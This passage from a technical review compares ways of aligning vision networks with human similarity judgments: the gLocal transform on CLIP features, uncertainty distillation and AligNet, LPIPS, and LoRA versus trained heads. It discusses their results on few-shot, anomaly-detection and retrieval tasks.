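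The temperature τ controls how local the term is. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest neighbour counts, and when τ is high, all images count about equally (at τ = 1, the truck's share is already 0.21). The team tried values from 0.1 to 1 and found little difference.

Even at a temperature of 0.1, the term is probably less local than its name suggests. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a cat and a traffic light have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so a neighbour of the cat at 0.95 gets only about ten times the traffic light's weight. The sum runs over more than a million images, and most of the total comes from images that are not similar to the cat. The term must therefore also constrain the overall arrangement of the images to some extent.

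The last setting, α, divides the weight between the human choices and the neighbours. The gLocal objective becomes the global one when α is 0, and it only preserves the original neighbours, without using the human choices, when α is 1. The team also tried α = 1 and found no improvement on other tasks.

Muttenthaler and colleagues searched a grid of values for λ, α, τ and the learning rate, and kept the combination that best predicted human choices. For the two CLIP models they examined in detail, the best λ and α were both 0.1. They did not use accuracy on other tasks to select the values, so any gains there did not come from tuning the transform to those tasks. They also argue that both the neighbour term and the penalty are probably necessary, because neither best value lay at the edge of the grid. Comparing the finished global and gLocal transforms is a better test, because the search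 measured only agreement with people and did not include α = 0.

### What happens to neighbours and to broad groups

In CLIP ViT-L/14, only 12.2% of the ImageNet validation images kept their nearest neighbour after the naive transform, compared with 73.7% after the global transform and 76.3% after the gLocal transform. So most of the improvement comes from pulling *W* towards *mI*, and the neighbour term adds only 2.6 percentage points.

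Losing a neighbour may not matter much if another photograph of the same breed replaces it, so the team also looked at the neighbours of a few example images. In the original and gLocal spaces, the neighbours tended to share the example's pose, colour and number of objects. The naive transform seemed to discard all of these and keep only the kind of thing shown. A few examples can't establish how general this is, but we would expect it from choices that mostly reflect broad categories.

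The team compared the global structure using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two feature spaces are. The calculation subtracts the average image from each space, then tabulates the dot products between every pair of images in that space. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, so rotating a space or enlarging it uniformly has no effect. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes representations with the same similarity structure as equivalent under CKA.

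There is a second way to write the same quantity:

```
CKA = Σ_ij v_i v'_j (u_i · u'_j)²  /  ( √(Σ_i v_i²) √(Σ_j v'_j²) )
```

Here *u_i* is the vector of the images' positions along the *i*-th principal component of one space, scaled to length 1, and *v_i* is the amount of variation along that component. Primed symbols refer to the other space. The formula compares every component of one space with every component of the other and weights each comparison by the variation along both components.

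Because of these weights, CKA is not very sensitive to small components. If a space has two components with variances of 9 and 1, and a transform deletes the smaller one, CKA between the old and new spaces is still 81 / (√82 × 9), or 0.994. A high CKA therefore suggests that broad structure has survived, but is poor evidence that detail has.

To deal with this, the team compared the full spaces, then only the ten largest components of each space, and then only the other 758. The global and gLocal features were closer to the naive features than to the original ones in the full spaces and in the ten largest components, but closer to the original ones in the remaining components. The two restricted transforms thus reproduce most of the naive transform's large-scale rearrangement and preserve much of the finer structure.

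The distances between individual THINGS photographs show what this means in practice. These four pairs come from the two ends of a ranking by how much the naive transform changed the distance:

| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| Cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |
| Handcuff and sugar cube | 0.273 | 1.308 | 0.904 |

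The naive transform shrinks the distance between the otter and the warthog to about one fiftieth of the original. The gLocal transform moves them slightly further apart, but it moves the cat much further from the traffic light, so the otter and the warthog are now close by comparison and still easy to tell apart.

The naive transform moved objects in the same category slightly closer together and objects in different categories much further apart, except for food and drink, which moved towards each other. Animals moved away from plants less than from anything else. The gLocal transform produced the same pattern of changes (*r* = 0.96), but they varied less in size. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) similarly reports that linear maps fitted to THINGS moved quite different models towards a shared geometry.

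### Predicting people and learning from five examples

The clearest results are for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT), which OpenAI trained on WIT, its own collection of images and captions. The table's first row gives accuracy on THINGS triplets of held-out objects. The next three rows give rank correlations with people's arrangements or ratings of other pictures, and the last two give averages over tasks that involve no similarity judgments.

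| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Arrangements, King and colleagues' images | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Arrangements, Cichy and colleagues' images | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Ratings, Peterson and colleagues' images | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
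| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Protecting the local structure lowers the score on THINGS by 0.08 percentage points, out of a gain of more than 13, and makes practically no difference on the other three datasets. The drop is larger for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.689 after the naive transform and 0.660 after gLocal. The original features reach only 0.314, so gLocal still keeps most of the improvement.

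The difference is far larger in the fifth row, which covers few-shot classification. In this test, a linear classifier learns from five labelled photographs per class. The naive transform lowers its average accuracy by 20 points, while the gLocal transform raises it by 2.2 points. The other two CLIP models with reported results for all three versions show the same pattern. The naive transform lowers their accuracy from 53.05% to 41.20% and from 71.10% to 50.71%, while gLocal raises it to 55.01% and 72.27%.

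The average covers six datasets, and gLocal helps most on those with broad classes. Entity-13 groups 260 kinds of ImageNet objects into 13 broad classes. The classifier learns each class from some kinds and has to recognize unseen ones. For example, it might learn "clothing" from coats and hats and then have to classify a sock. Accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94%. On a dataset of 397 kinds of scene it rose from 69.87% to 71.13%, and on a dataset of textures from 62.84% to 63.27%.

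In anomaly detection, the system gets images of one "normal" class, such as cats, and has to spot test images from outside it. The team scored each test image by its average cosine distance from the five nearest images of the normal class. The percentages in the table are the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%. The largest gain, from 73.69% to 87.11%, came on a test where the normal images in training and testing belonged to different subclasses of the same broad class.

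The map learned from photographs of only 1,854 objects, while CLIP had trained on hundreds of millions of images. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features already contained the concepts people use to organize objects, but that contrastive training had not arranged its feature space by those concepts. This conclusion is reasonable for the concepts the map uses, because a linear map can only reweight and combine existing features.

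The neighbour term makes almost no difference on these tasks for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT). The global transform, which lacks the term, averages 69.92% in few-shot classification and 95.49% in anomaly detection, against 69.91% and 95.19% for gLocal. Across the eight networks in the paper, gLocal is usually a little better, by at most 2 points on few-shot classification, but the global transform is 3.6 points better in anomaly detection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Most of gLocal's advantage over the naive transform therefore comes from pulling the transform towards the scaled identity instead of towards zero.

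### Why rescaling can hurt a classifier

The loss of 20 points may not mean that the naive transform destroyed information. An invertible linear map keeps all the information in the features, because another linear map can undo it, but it can still make a classifier much worse. The explanation below is consistent with the paper's methods, but the team did not test it.

A linear classifier multiplies the features by a set of weights *v* and adds the results. On the transformed features, it computes *v* · *Wx*, which equals (*W*ᵀ*v*) · *x*. The shift *b* only adds a constant, which the classifier can absorb. If *W* is invertible, every linear classifier on the original features has an exact counterpart on the transformed ones, so a learner with unlimited examples and no penalty on its weights would do equally well on both.

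With few training examples, the scale of the features affects what a classifier learns. Suppose one feature describes coat pattern, and a classifier needs a weight of 1 on it to tell two breeds apart. If *W* shrinks this feature a hundredfold, the classifier needs a weight of 100 to draw the same boundary. A penalty on squared weights is then 10,000 times as large, so the classifier will probably rely on larger features that happen to separate the few training photographs.

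The paper's appendix confirms that the classifier, a logistic regression, had a penalty on squared weights. The team chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation from a grid running from 0.0001 to 1,000,000. A range this wide could compensate for *W* shrinking all features equally, but not for uneven shrinking, because the same strength applies to every direction.

Weakening the penalty doesn't remove the problem either. Five photographs for each of the 13 classes in Entity-13 give only 65 examples for 768 features, so many classifiers will fit them perfectly. Even a very weak penalty favours the classifiers with small weights, and which ones those are depends on the scale of the features.

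This would also explain why the gLocal transform improves accuracy without adding any information about the image. It enlarges the directions that separate broad categories, so a classifier trained on few examples can find them more easily. The team saw the largest benefits with the fewest training examples, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

The weak point is the assumption that the naive *W* is invertible, which the paper does not establish and which there is some reason to doubt. Leaving *b* aside, the similarities depend only on *M* = *W*ᵀ*W*, and the sum of the squared entries of *W* equals the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*. The naive penalty is therefore linear in *M*, and linear penalties tend to set weak directions to exactly zero. Training in small steps usually leaves these directions tiny instead, but *W* may still lose some information at the exact optimum.

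To separate the two possibilities, one could rescale the naive features so that every direction varies equally, then retrain the few-shot classifier. If accuracy returned to about the level of the original features rescaled in the same way, the information was still there. Keeping the original features avoids the question, because they can be recovered from the transformed ones only if *W* is invertible.

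The anomaly detector learns no weights, so it can't undo any shrinking, yet the naive transform improved its average for CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT). In most of these tests, the detector has to separate one class from many quite different ones, so larger differences between broad categories should help. However, the average for the LAION-2B model fell from 94.79% to 93.09%.

### Where the gLocal transform fails

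The table gives the change in five-shot accuracy, in percentage points, when gLocal-transformed features replace the original ones. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and its coarse version merges the classes into 20. The first four networks learned from captioned images and the last four from ImageNet labels.

| Network | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | CIFAR-100 coarse | CIFAR-100 | Scenes | Textures |
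|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (WIT) | +4.0 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) | +6.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | +3.7 | +3.1 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | +5.3 | +2.3 | +1.1 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| AlexNet | +4.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −7.3 | −6.5 |
| VGG-16 | +4.7 | +1.3 | −2.1 | −6.5 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
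| ResNet-18 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | +9.9 | +4.0 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −2.5 |

For the CLIP models, the gains shrink as the classes become finer, and the two LAION models do slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and textures. This is consistent with the human data, which contain almost no information about how to arrange textures.

The networks trained on ImageNet do much worse. Outside the two Entity datasets, the appendix shows that gLocal lowered their scores in all sixteen cases, by up to 7.4 points, although the main text describes "almost no impact". gLocal also lowered their scores in 35 of 36 comparisons in the one-class anomaly detection tests, by up to 8.4 points. Muttenthaler and colleagues report no improvement in anomaly detection for these networks.

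The team suggests that the transform works only if the backbone already represents the concepts people use, and that ImageNet features may not. The 2022 comparison gives some support for this, since AlexNet stayed far below the CLIP models on THINGS even with a linear map. Another possible reason is that the settings chosen for a network with poor features protect its local structure too weakly, because the team chose settings by agreement with people alone. The paper reports neighbour retention only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so its results can't rule this out.

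Results with Tip-Adapter, a few-shot method that combines CLIP's image and text features, are also mixed. For CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT) on CIFAR-100, adding gLocal raised accuracy from 45.79% to 64.51%, but the ordinary classifier reached 72.22% without Tip-Adapter or gLocal. For the LAION-400M model, gLocal lowered the score on all six datasets.

### Reversing the human choices

The team tested whether any moderate change to the features would have helped, whatever the judgments were. They made a "human-adversarial" dataset by replacing the person's odd one out in each triplet with one of the other two images, picked at random. They then fitted the gLocal transform to these answers with the same settings as before.

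For all the CLIP models, the result was slightly worse than the original features and much worse than the ordinary gLocal transform. In some cases the transform hardly changed the features, and in others it made them substantially worse. The penalty and the neighbour term therefore do not produce the gains by themselves.

The control using answers chosen to contradict people is weaker evidence that the judgments had to come from people. Those answers also contradict the broad categories behind most THINGS choices, so they were bound to be bad for recognizing those categories. A more demanding control would have used a dictionary's hierarchy of nouns, or another network, to pick the odd one out. If that had worked as well as human judgments, the benefit would come from knowledge of broad categories, which other sources can also provide. The 2026 network trained on only eight broad classes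 suggests that such knowledge can help a network a great deal.

### Soft labels in place of single choices

For AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the human targets in the objective. A response to a triplet records which image one person picked, but not whether the choice was obvious or close. Their method, uncertainty distillation, replaces each response with three probabilities, one for each pair being the most similar. The probabilities come from VICE, the method that learns dimensions for the THINGS objects from the triplets alone.

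*VICE* (2022) introduced a method that learns a mean and a spread for every object on every dimension, so it represents how uncertain each value is. To keep the dimensions interpretable, the method requires values to be non-negative and uses a prior with a narrow spike at zero and a wide slab for other values. The spike is there because most dimensions are irrelevant to most objects. A hammer, for example, should have a value near zero on a dimension for food.

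To label a triplet, the AligNet team drew 50 random sets of values from the distributions that VICE had learned. For each set, they calculated the probability of each of the three pairs with the usual softmax, and then averaged the 50 results. They chose 50 because it gave the best predictions on validation data. With *p* for these averaged probabilities and *q* for those of the transformed network, the objective is

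```
L_soft + λ‖W − mI‖²      with      L_soft = average over triplets of  Σ p log(p / q)
```

The sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet and is zero when *q* equals *p*. Suppose VICE gives the pairs probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the person picked the first. With the person's single choice as the label, a network that predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.11, and one that predicts VICE's probabilities exactly has a loss of 0.51. With VICE's probabilities as soft labels, the losses are 0.32 and 0, so the overconfident network now has the higher loss.

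With enough responses to the same triplet, single choices would lead to the same probabilities. But THINGS covers a tiny share of the possible triplets, and most of those have very few responses. VICE can estimate the disagreement about one triplet from responses to many others that contain the same objects. However, the readout then learns from a model of people's choices, including that model's mistakes.

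The objective has no neighbour term. It is the same as the global transform's objective except for the soft labels, so only the pull towards *mI* protects the local structure. The team applied it to the image features of SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and captions, and reached 61.7% on the THINGS test data. The gLocal transform reached slightly less, 60.05%, on CLIP ViT-L/14 (WIT), but the gain can't be credited to the soft labels because the backbones differ.

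Muttenthaler and colleagues state that uncertainty distillation matches the gLocal transform on other tasks and predicts human uncertainty better than the global transform, with almost no trade-off between agreement with people and performance on other tasks. The claim about other tasks is plausible because the global transform already came within about a point of gLocal for all four CLIP models in 2023. The neighbour term therefore seems unnecessary for CLIP-like backbones, and it requires a pass over more than a million ImageNet images.

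## Training a head or the backbone on the same judgments

The results so far can't show whether training the backbone predicts human judgments better than training a head, because the gLocal transform and AligNet differ in their backbones and labels as well as in the part they train. Researchers have made fairer comparisons, using the same backbone and labels for both approaches, with distorted image patches, ratings of photo quality and pictures of dogs. Training the backbone usually predicts judgments better on images like the training images, by a margin that depends on how flexible the head is. In the oldest of these studies, the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar images.

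A head is the small trained network on top of a backbone. If the backbone is frozen, the head is a readout.

### Distorted image patches

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) built a measure of how different two versions of an image look. Comparing pixels measures this badly, because blurring an image makes it look very different while barely changing its pixel values.

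The BAPPS dataset contains human similarity judgments of 64-by-64-pixel image patches. Mechanical Turk workers saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The patches are small so that workers would judge appearance rather than what the picture showed. The training set has about 151,000 of these triplets, with two judgments each. Some distortions are ordinary, such as noise, blur, shifts and compression, and others are artifacts produced by 96 small neural networks.

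One test used new patches with the same kinds of distortion. Another used the output of real algorithms that enlarge images, deblur video, colour black-and-white photographs or fill in missing video frames. No model had trained on these outputs.

The measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the activity of two patches in several layers of a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. LPIPS scales the channels at each position to length 1 and then computes

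```
d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of the average over positions of  Σ_k ( w_k (y_k − y₀_k) )²
```

Here *y_k* is the activity of channel *k* for one patch, *y₀_k* is its activity for the other, and *w_k* is the channel's weight. During training, a small extra network turns the two distances in a triplet into the probability that people choose one patch over the other.

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions. "Lin" freezes the network and trains only the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG). It is a readout with one weight per feature, like the one Peterson and colleagues fitted in 2016, but its features come from five layers. "Tune" starts from the same pretrained network and trains all of its weights, about 14.7 million in VGG's convolutional layers. "Scratch" trains the same architecture from random weights. The table gives the percentage of individual human judgments that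 each version matched, where guessing would match 50%.

| Network | Version | Familiar distortions | Real algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Unweighted features | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| AlexNet | Lin | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| AlexNet | Tune | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet | Scratch | 80.2 | 65.2 |
| VGG | Unweighted features | 75.7 | 62.6 |
| VGG | Lin | 79.4 | 64.1 |
| VGG | Tune | 81.4 | 64.0 |
| VGG | Scratch | 80.8 | 64.6 |
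| People | Agreement with each other | 82.6 | 69.5 |

The last row gives the chance that two people agree, which is lower than the noise ceiling. If four out of five people choose the same patch, two people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while the ceiling is 80%. The models therefore have more room to improve than the row suggests.

On familiar distortions, training the whole network beat training only the channel weights by about two points for both AlexNet and VGG. On the real algorithms, training the whole network was slightly worse, by 1.0 point for AlexNet and 0.1 for VGG. SqueezeNet also did slightly worse on the real algorithms, scoring 64.5% with "tune" and 65.1% with "lin".

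The two points that tuning gained on familiar distortions did not carry over to real algorithms. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that tuning lowers performance on real algorithms. The tuned networks did score below "lin", but the differences are small, and only AlexNet did worse than its own unweighted features. One possible reason the gain did not carry over is that the tuned networks learned the particular distortions instead of building on their pretrained features. The "scratch" network, which started from random weights, came within 0.6 points of the tuned one on familiar distortions, so 300,000 judgments were enough to learn these distortions without pretraining.

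Later researchers questioned whether such a measure needs human labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes PIM, a 2020 measure that learns without human judgments and performs about as well as LPIPS on BAPPS.

### Nonlinear heads and LoRA

"Lin" can only rescale channels, and even a full linear map cannot make the weight of one feature depend on another, which a nonlinear head can do. Take two features, "animal" and "large", and suppose people notice size in animals but ignore it in tools. An elephant is (1, 1), a mouse (1, 0), a ladder (0, 1) and a screwdriver (0, 0). The elephant differs from the mouse by (0, 1), and the ladder differs from the screwdriver by the same amount, so any linear map leaves these two distances equal.

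A unit that computes max(0, animal + large − 1) solves the problem. It gives 1 for the elephant and 0 for the other three, so it separates the elephant from the mouse but not the ladder from the screwdriver. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network made of many such units between two linear maps.

An MLP still receives only the backbone's output. If two images have nearly the same feature vector, the MLP could in principle magnify the difference, but it would need enough training examples to learn which tiny differences matter.

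LoRA works inside the backbone. With its two small trained tables written as *A* and *B*, a layer with weights *W* and input *x* computes

```
W x + (α / r) B A x
```

*A* has *r* rows, and *B* has *r* columns. Each row of *A* computes one number from the layer's input, and the matching column of *B* sets how much of that number to add to each of the layer's outputs. The rank *r* is the number of new signals the layer can use, and α is a constant that scales their effect. *B* usually starts at zero, so training begins with the original network. Adding the product of the two tables to *W* after training lets the network run as fast as the original.

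Researchers often apply LoRA to the attention layers of a vision transformer. The transformer cuts an image into patches, and attention passes information between them. The query and key weights control how much each patch draws on every other patch, and the value and output weights control what information it takes from them. Fine-tuning these weights can, for example, make the network use more background information before it condenses the image into one vector.

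### Ratings of image quality

People can also rate a picture's quality without comparing it to another picture. Yadav, Ta and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Vision-Language Foundations for No-Reference Image Quality Assessment*, trained networks to predict the average rating. Their backbone was the image encoder of SigLIP2-SO400M, a network trained on images and captions, and their head was a three-layer MLP with about 800,000 weights. They trained either the head alone, the head with rank-4 LoRA on the query and key weights, or the head with the whole backbone.

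The team tried two versions of the head. In one, both hidden layers use LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the other, the first hidden layer uses a sigmoid, which maps every value to between 0 and 1. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings on held-out images, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | LeakyReLU, frozen | LeakyReLU, LoRA | LeakyReLU, full | Sigmoid, frozen | Sigmoid, LoRA | Sigmoid, full |
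|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIVE (social media photos) | 0.451 | 0.533 | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.521 | 0.561 |
| SPAQ (smartphone photos) | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| CLIVE (everyday photos) | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.730 | 0.827 | 0.909 | 0.882 |
| KonIQ10K (crowd-rated photos) | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| KADID10K (artificial distortions) | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.685 | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.963 |
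| AGIQA3K (AI-generated images) | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.632 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| AGIQA1K (AI-generated images) | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.779 | 0.842 | 0.872 | 0.845 |

LoRA beat the frozen backbone on all seven benchmarks with the LeakyReLU head, and on all but FLIVE, the largest dataset, with the sigmoid head. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid limited LoRA's performance on FLIVE. Once a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1, changes in its input have almost no effect, so the LoRA weights receive little signal to learn from.

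LoRA's advantage with the LeakyReLU head ranges from 0.004 on AGIQA1K to 0.082 on FLIVE. These scores don't support the range of roughly 0.03 to 0.20 given in the main text. On the two datasets of AI-generated images, the gaps with this head are smaller than the variation between runs, so LoRA has a clear lead only on the other five datasets.

Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, was much less reliable. With the LeakyReLU head, the three runs on KADID10K had a standard deviation of 0.395, which suggests that at least one of them failed outright. Full fine-tuning was stable with the sigmoid head and did about as well as LoRA.

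The frozen and LoRA versions had the same nonlinear head, so the gain from LoRA can't come from adding nonlinearity to a linear readout. But LoRA also added trainable weights, and the comparison doesn't control for that. The team trained on one dataset and tested on another only with LoRA, so they didn't repeat the comparison that had made the difference for LPIPS, and it remains unclear whether LoRA's advantage over a frozen backbone would hold on unfamiliar images.

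### CLIP with equal numbers of trained weights

In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (September 2026), Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues trained a linear head, an MLP head and LoRA on the same similarity scores for 1,000 photographs of dogs from 25 breeds, controlling for the number of trained weights. The backbone was CLIP ViT-B/16, which turns an image into 512 numbers.

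The scores came from Qwen3.5-397B, a large vision-language model, and not from people. The model saw two photographs at a time and rated their similarity from 1 to 9. The main prompt asked about breed, build, coat colour and markings. Four other prompts asked only about colour and lighting, pose and viewpoint, coat texture, or background. For the main prompt, the model scored 44,450 pairs. (DreamSim, a 2023 similarity metric that Ghiasvand and colleagues discuss as related work, did learn from people. Its training data, the NIGHTS dataset, consist of human comparisons of synthetic image triplets.)

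The three options have the following numbers of trained weights on the image side:

- The linear head is a 512 by 512 table, with 262,144 weights. It starts as the identity, so it initially leaves the features unchanged.
- The MLP head adds a correction to the original features, which it computes with 2,304 hidden units. It has 2 × 512 × 2,304 weights plus 2,816 constants, or 2,362,112 in total.
- LoRA has rank 32 and adapts four tables of 768 by 768 in each of 12 layers. Each table needs 2 × 768 × 32 new weights, which makes 2,359,296 in total.

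The MLP and LoRA thus differ by about 0.1%. Training used batches of 32 photographs and minimized the squared difference between the model's similarities and those of the vision-language model. A second loss term, the anchor, kept CLIP's matches between images and the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes close to their original values. All three options also trained 1,572,864 LoRA weights in CLIP's text encoder, which affect image similarity only through the anchor.

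The test used 250 new photographs of the same breeds. The table gives fidelity, the paper's term for the rank correlation between each model's similarities and the vision-language model's scores. The team trained a separate model for each prompt.

| Prompt | Original CLIP | Linear head | MLP head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed | 0.28 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.794 |
| Colour and lighting | 0.34 | 0.491 | 0.673 | 0.747 |
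| Pose and viewpoint | 0.49 | 0.564 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| Coat texture | 0.19 | 0.699 | 0.826 | 0.874 |
| Background | 0.27 | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.621 | 0.759 | 0.816 |

The methods rank in the same order for every prompt. On average, the linear head achieves about 60% of LoRA's improvement over the original features, and the MLP almost 90%. CLIP's output therefore contains most of the information needed to imitate these scores, including information about the background, but a linear map can't make full use of it.

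The difference is larger in a retrieval test. Each photograph serves as a query, and the model ranks the others by cosine similarity. The score is high when photographs of the same class as the query come first (100 is perfect). The class labels come from the datasets, so this test doesn't depend on the vision-language model. All three models had been trained only on dogs, with the breed prompt.

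| Test images | Original CLIP | Linear head | MLP head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds not in training | 22.1 | +13.9 | +22.8 | +38.1 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 70.0 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| Textures | 44.1 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +6.2 |
| Flowers | 77.4 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +8.9 |
| Cars | 67.2 | +3.7 | +5.5 | +14.7 |
| Pets | 58.2 | +14.6 | +22.0 | +29.0 |

The MLP head achieves only 60% of LoRA's improvement on new dog breeds, and 35% to 37% on cars, flowers and textures. Some of the pets are dogs, which probably explains the large gains on pets. The heads' gains on other ImageNet classes may be due to chance, because that test has only 200 images. In a separate experiment, a gain of 1.9 points on the same images was not statistically significant.

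This result need not contradict the LPIPS one, where the advantage of training the backbone disappeared on unfamiliar material, because the tests measure different things. BAPPS measured whether the model still agreed with people, while retrieval measures whether images of the same class are close together. A model that has learned which details distinguish dog breeds may well be better at telling car models apart, even if it would not match anyone's judgments of how similar two cars are.

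LoRA's restriction to a few directions per layer may also help. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 hardly changed the fidelity for breed but lowered retrieval on new breeds from 60.2 to 53.9. The anchor contributed little to the retrieval gains, since LoRA without it still scored 59.4.

Without the anchor, fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by finding the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The original CLIP averages 61.8% over 12 benchmarks. CLIP fine-tuned with LoRA on the breed scores reached 62.3% with the anchor and 56.7% without it. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, dropped from 60.6% to 59.2% even with the anchor.

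The comparison includes no zero-shot scores for the two heads. A head need not reduce zero-shot accuracy, because the original vector can still be used for classification, as long as the original text encoder is kept too. With LoRA, getting both the original and the adapted vector requires running the image through the network twice.

### Capacity or access to earlier layers

LoRA could have beaten the heads because it has more capacity to fit complicated patterns, or because it has access to earlier layers, which still contain information that the network's output lacks or barely shows.

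Capacity clearly matters for the linear head. Replacing it with the MLP raises mean fidelity from 0.621 to 0.759, which closes about 70% of the gap to LoRA without changing the image backbone. The MLP has nine times as many weights and is also nonlinear, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A linear head on the same 512 features can't match the MLP's capacity, because any stack of linear maps is equivalent to a single 512 by 512 matrix.

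The number of weights can't explain the rest of the gap, since the MLP and LoRA have practically the same number. Even with rank 8, where LoRA has only 589,824 weights on the image side, a quarter as many as the MLP, adapting the backbone worked better than adding an MLP at the end. LoRA reached a fidelity of 0.784 for breed, against 0.734 for the MLP, and a retrieval score of 60.7 on new breeds, against about 44.9.

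This is good evidence that the location of the trained weights matters, but an equal number of weights doesn't mean equal capacity. The MLP has one hidden layer, whereas a change that LoRA makes in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so a small number of weights can have complicated effects on the output. The team could have controlled for this by adding a deeper head with the same number of weights.

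A model may need to change its earlier layers, or it may only need to read them. The heads in the CLIP study do neither, because they receive only the final 512 numbers. The "lin" version of LPIPS reads five layers without changing any. With AlexNet, these layers were not equally useful, since about 80% of the LPIPS weights on the first layer became zero in training, but only 28% of those on the last.

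Training a head that reads several layers of a frozen backbone would distinguish the two possibilities. If such a head matched LoRA on the dog photographs, the original network would already contain the information, and using it would not require changing the weights. If the head fell short, that would suggest the earlier layers have to compute something new. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test this kind of head.

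The training settings may also explain part of the gap. The team tuned the learning rate for LoRA and used the same value, 0.00001, for both heads. The optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight can move by roughly 0.03 over 3,000 steps. The diagonal entries of the linear head, which start at 1, would therefore end no lower than about 0.97. The head can still shrink a direction strongly through small coordinated changes to many entries, but it may not have had time to reach its best fit. When Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned a whole backbone, they gave the head a learning rate 20 times that of the backbone. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that their shared settings don't show the best each option can do.

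The study's labels come from a vision-language model, which limits what the results imply about people. The model gives one fairly consistent score per pair, while two people often disagree. Noisy labels make overfitting more likely, usually hurting flexible models most, so LoRA's advantage could be smaller with human judgments. The scores also have no noise ceiling in the sense used for THINGS, and a fidelity of 0.816 can't be compared with accuracy on human choices.

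Fine-tuning probably also helps most when the judgments depend on details that the backbone's output represents poorly. All the training pairs in the CLIP study show dogs, so the scores depend on fine details that CLIP's output may represent only weakly. THINGS triplets mostly depend on broad categories, and a linear map on CLIP's features already gets most of the way to the noise ceiling on them. The results of Born and colleagues fit this explanation, since only the supervised ViT among their three backbones gained much from fine-tuning once a linear map was on top.

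## Fine-tuning the backbone with a human-aligned teacher

Fine-tuning works best with labels for many different images, and people have judged comparatively few. The THINGS responses cover only 1,854 photographs, while a medium-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) has about 87 million weights. When the AligNet team fine-tuned two such networks directly on the THINGS responses, the networks overfitted. With almost every setting the team tried, the fine-tuned networks were worse than the originals at recognizing ImageNet classes from a single labelled example. They also predicted THINGS choices less well than the same networks trained with AligNet.

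AligNet makes up for the shortage of human judgments by using a readout to generate labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the readout to the THINGS judgments on top of one large network, the teacher. They then fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the readout's labels for triplets of new photographs.

### From 1,854 photographs to ten million triplets

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which describes each image with 1,152 numbers. The team chose it because networks trained on captions had done well in the 2022 comparison, and it was the strongest of them on standard vision benchmarks at the time. They fitted its readout by uncertainty distillation, the only step in the pipeline that uses human judgments, and this raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.70%.

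The team next applied the teacher and its readout to the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet and sorted the resulting vectors into 500 clusters with *k*-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. To make a triplet, the team drew two images at random from one cluster and a third from another.

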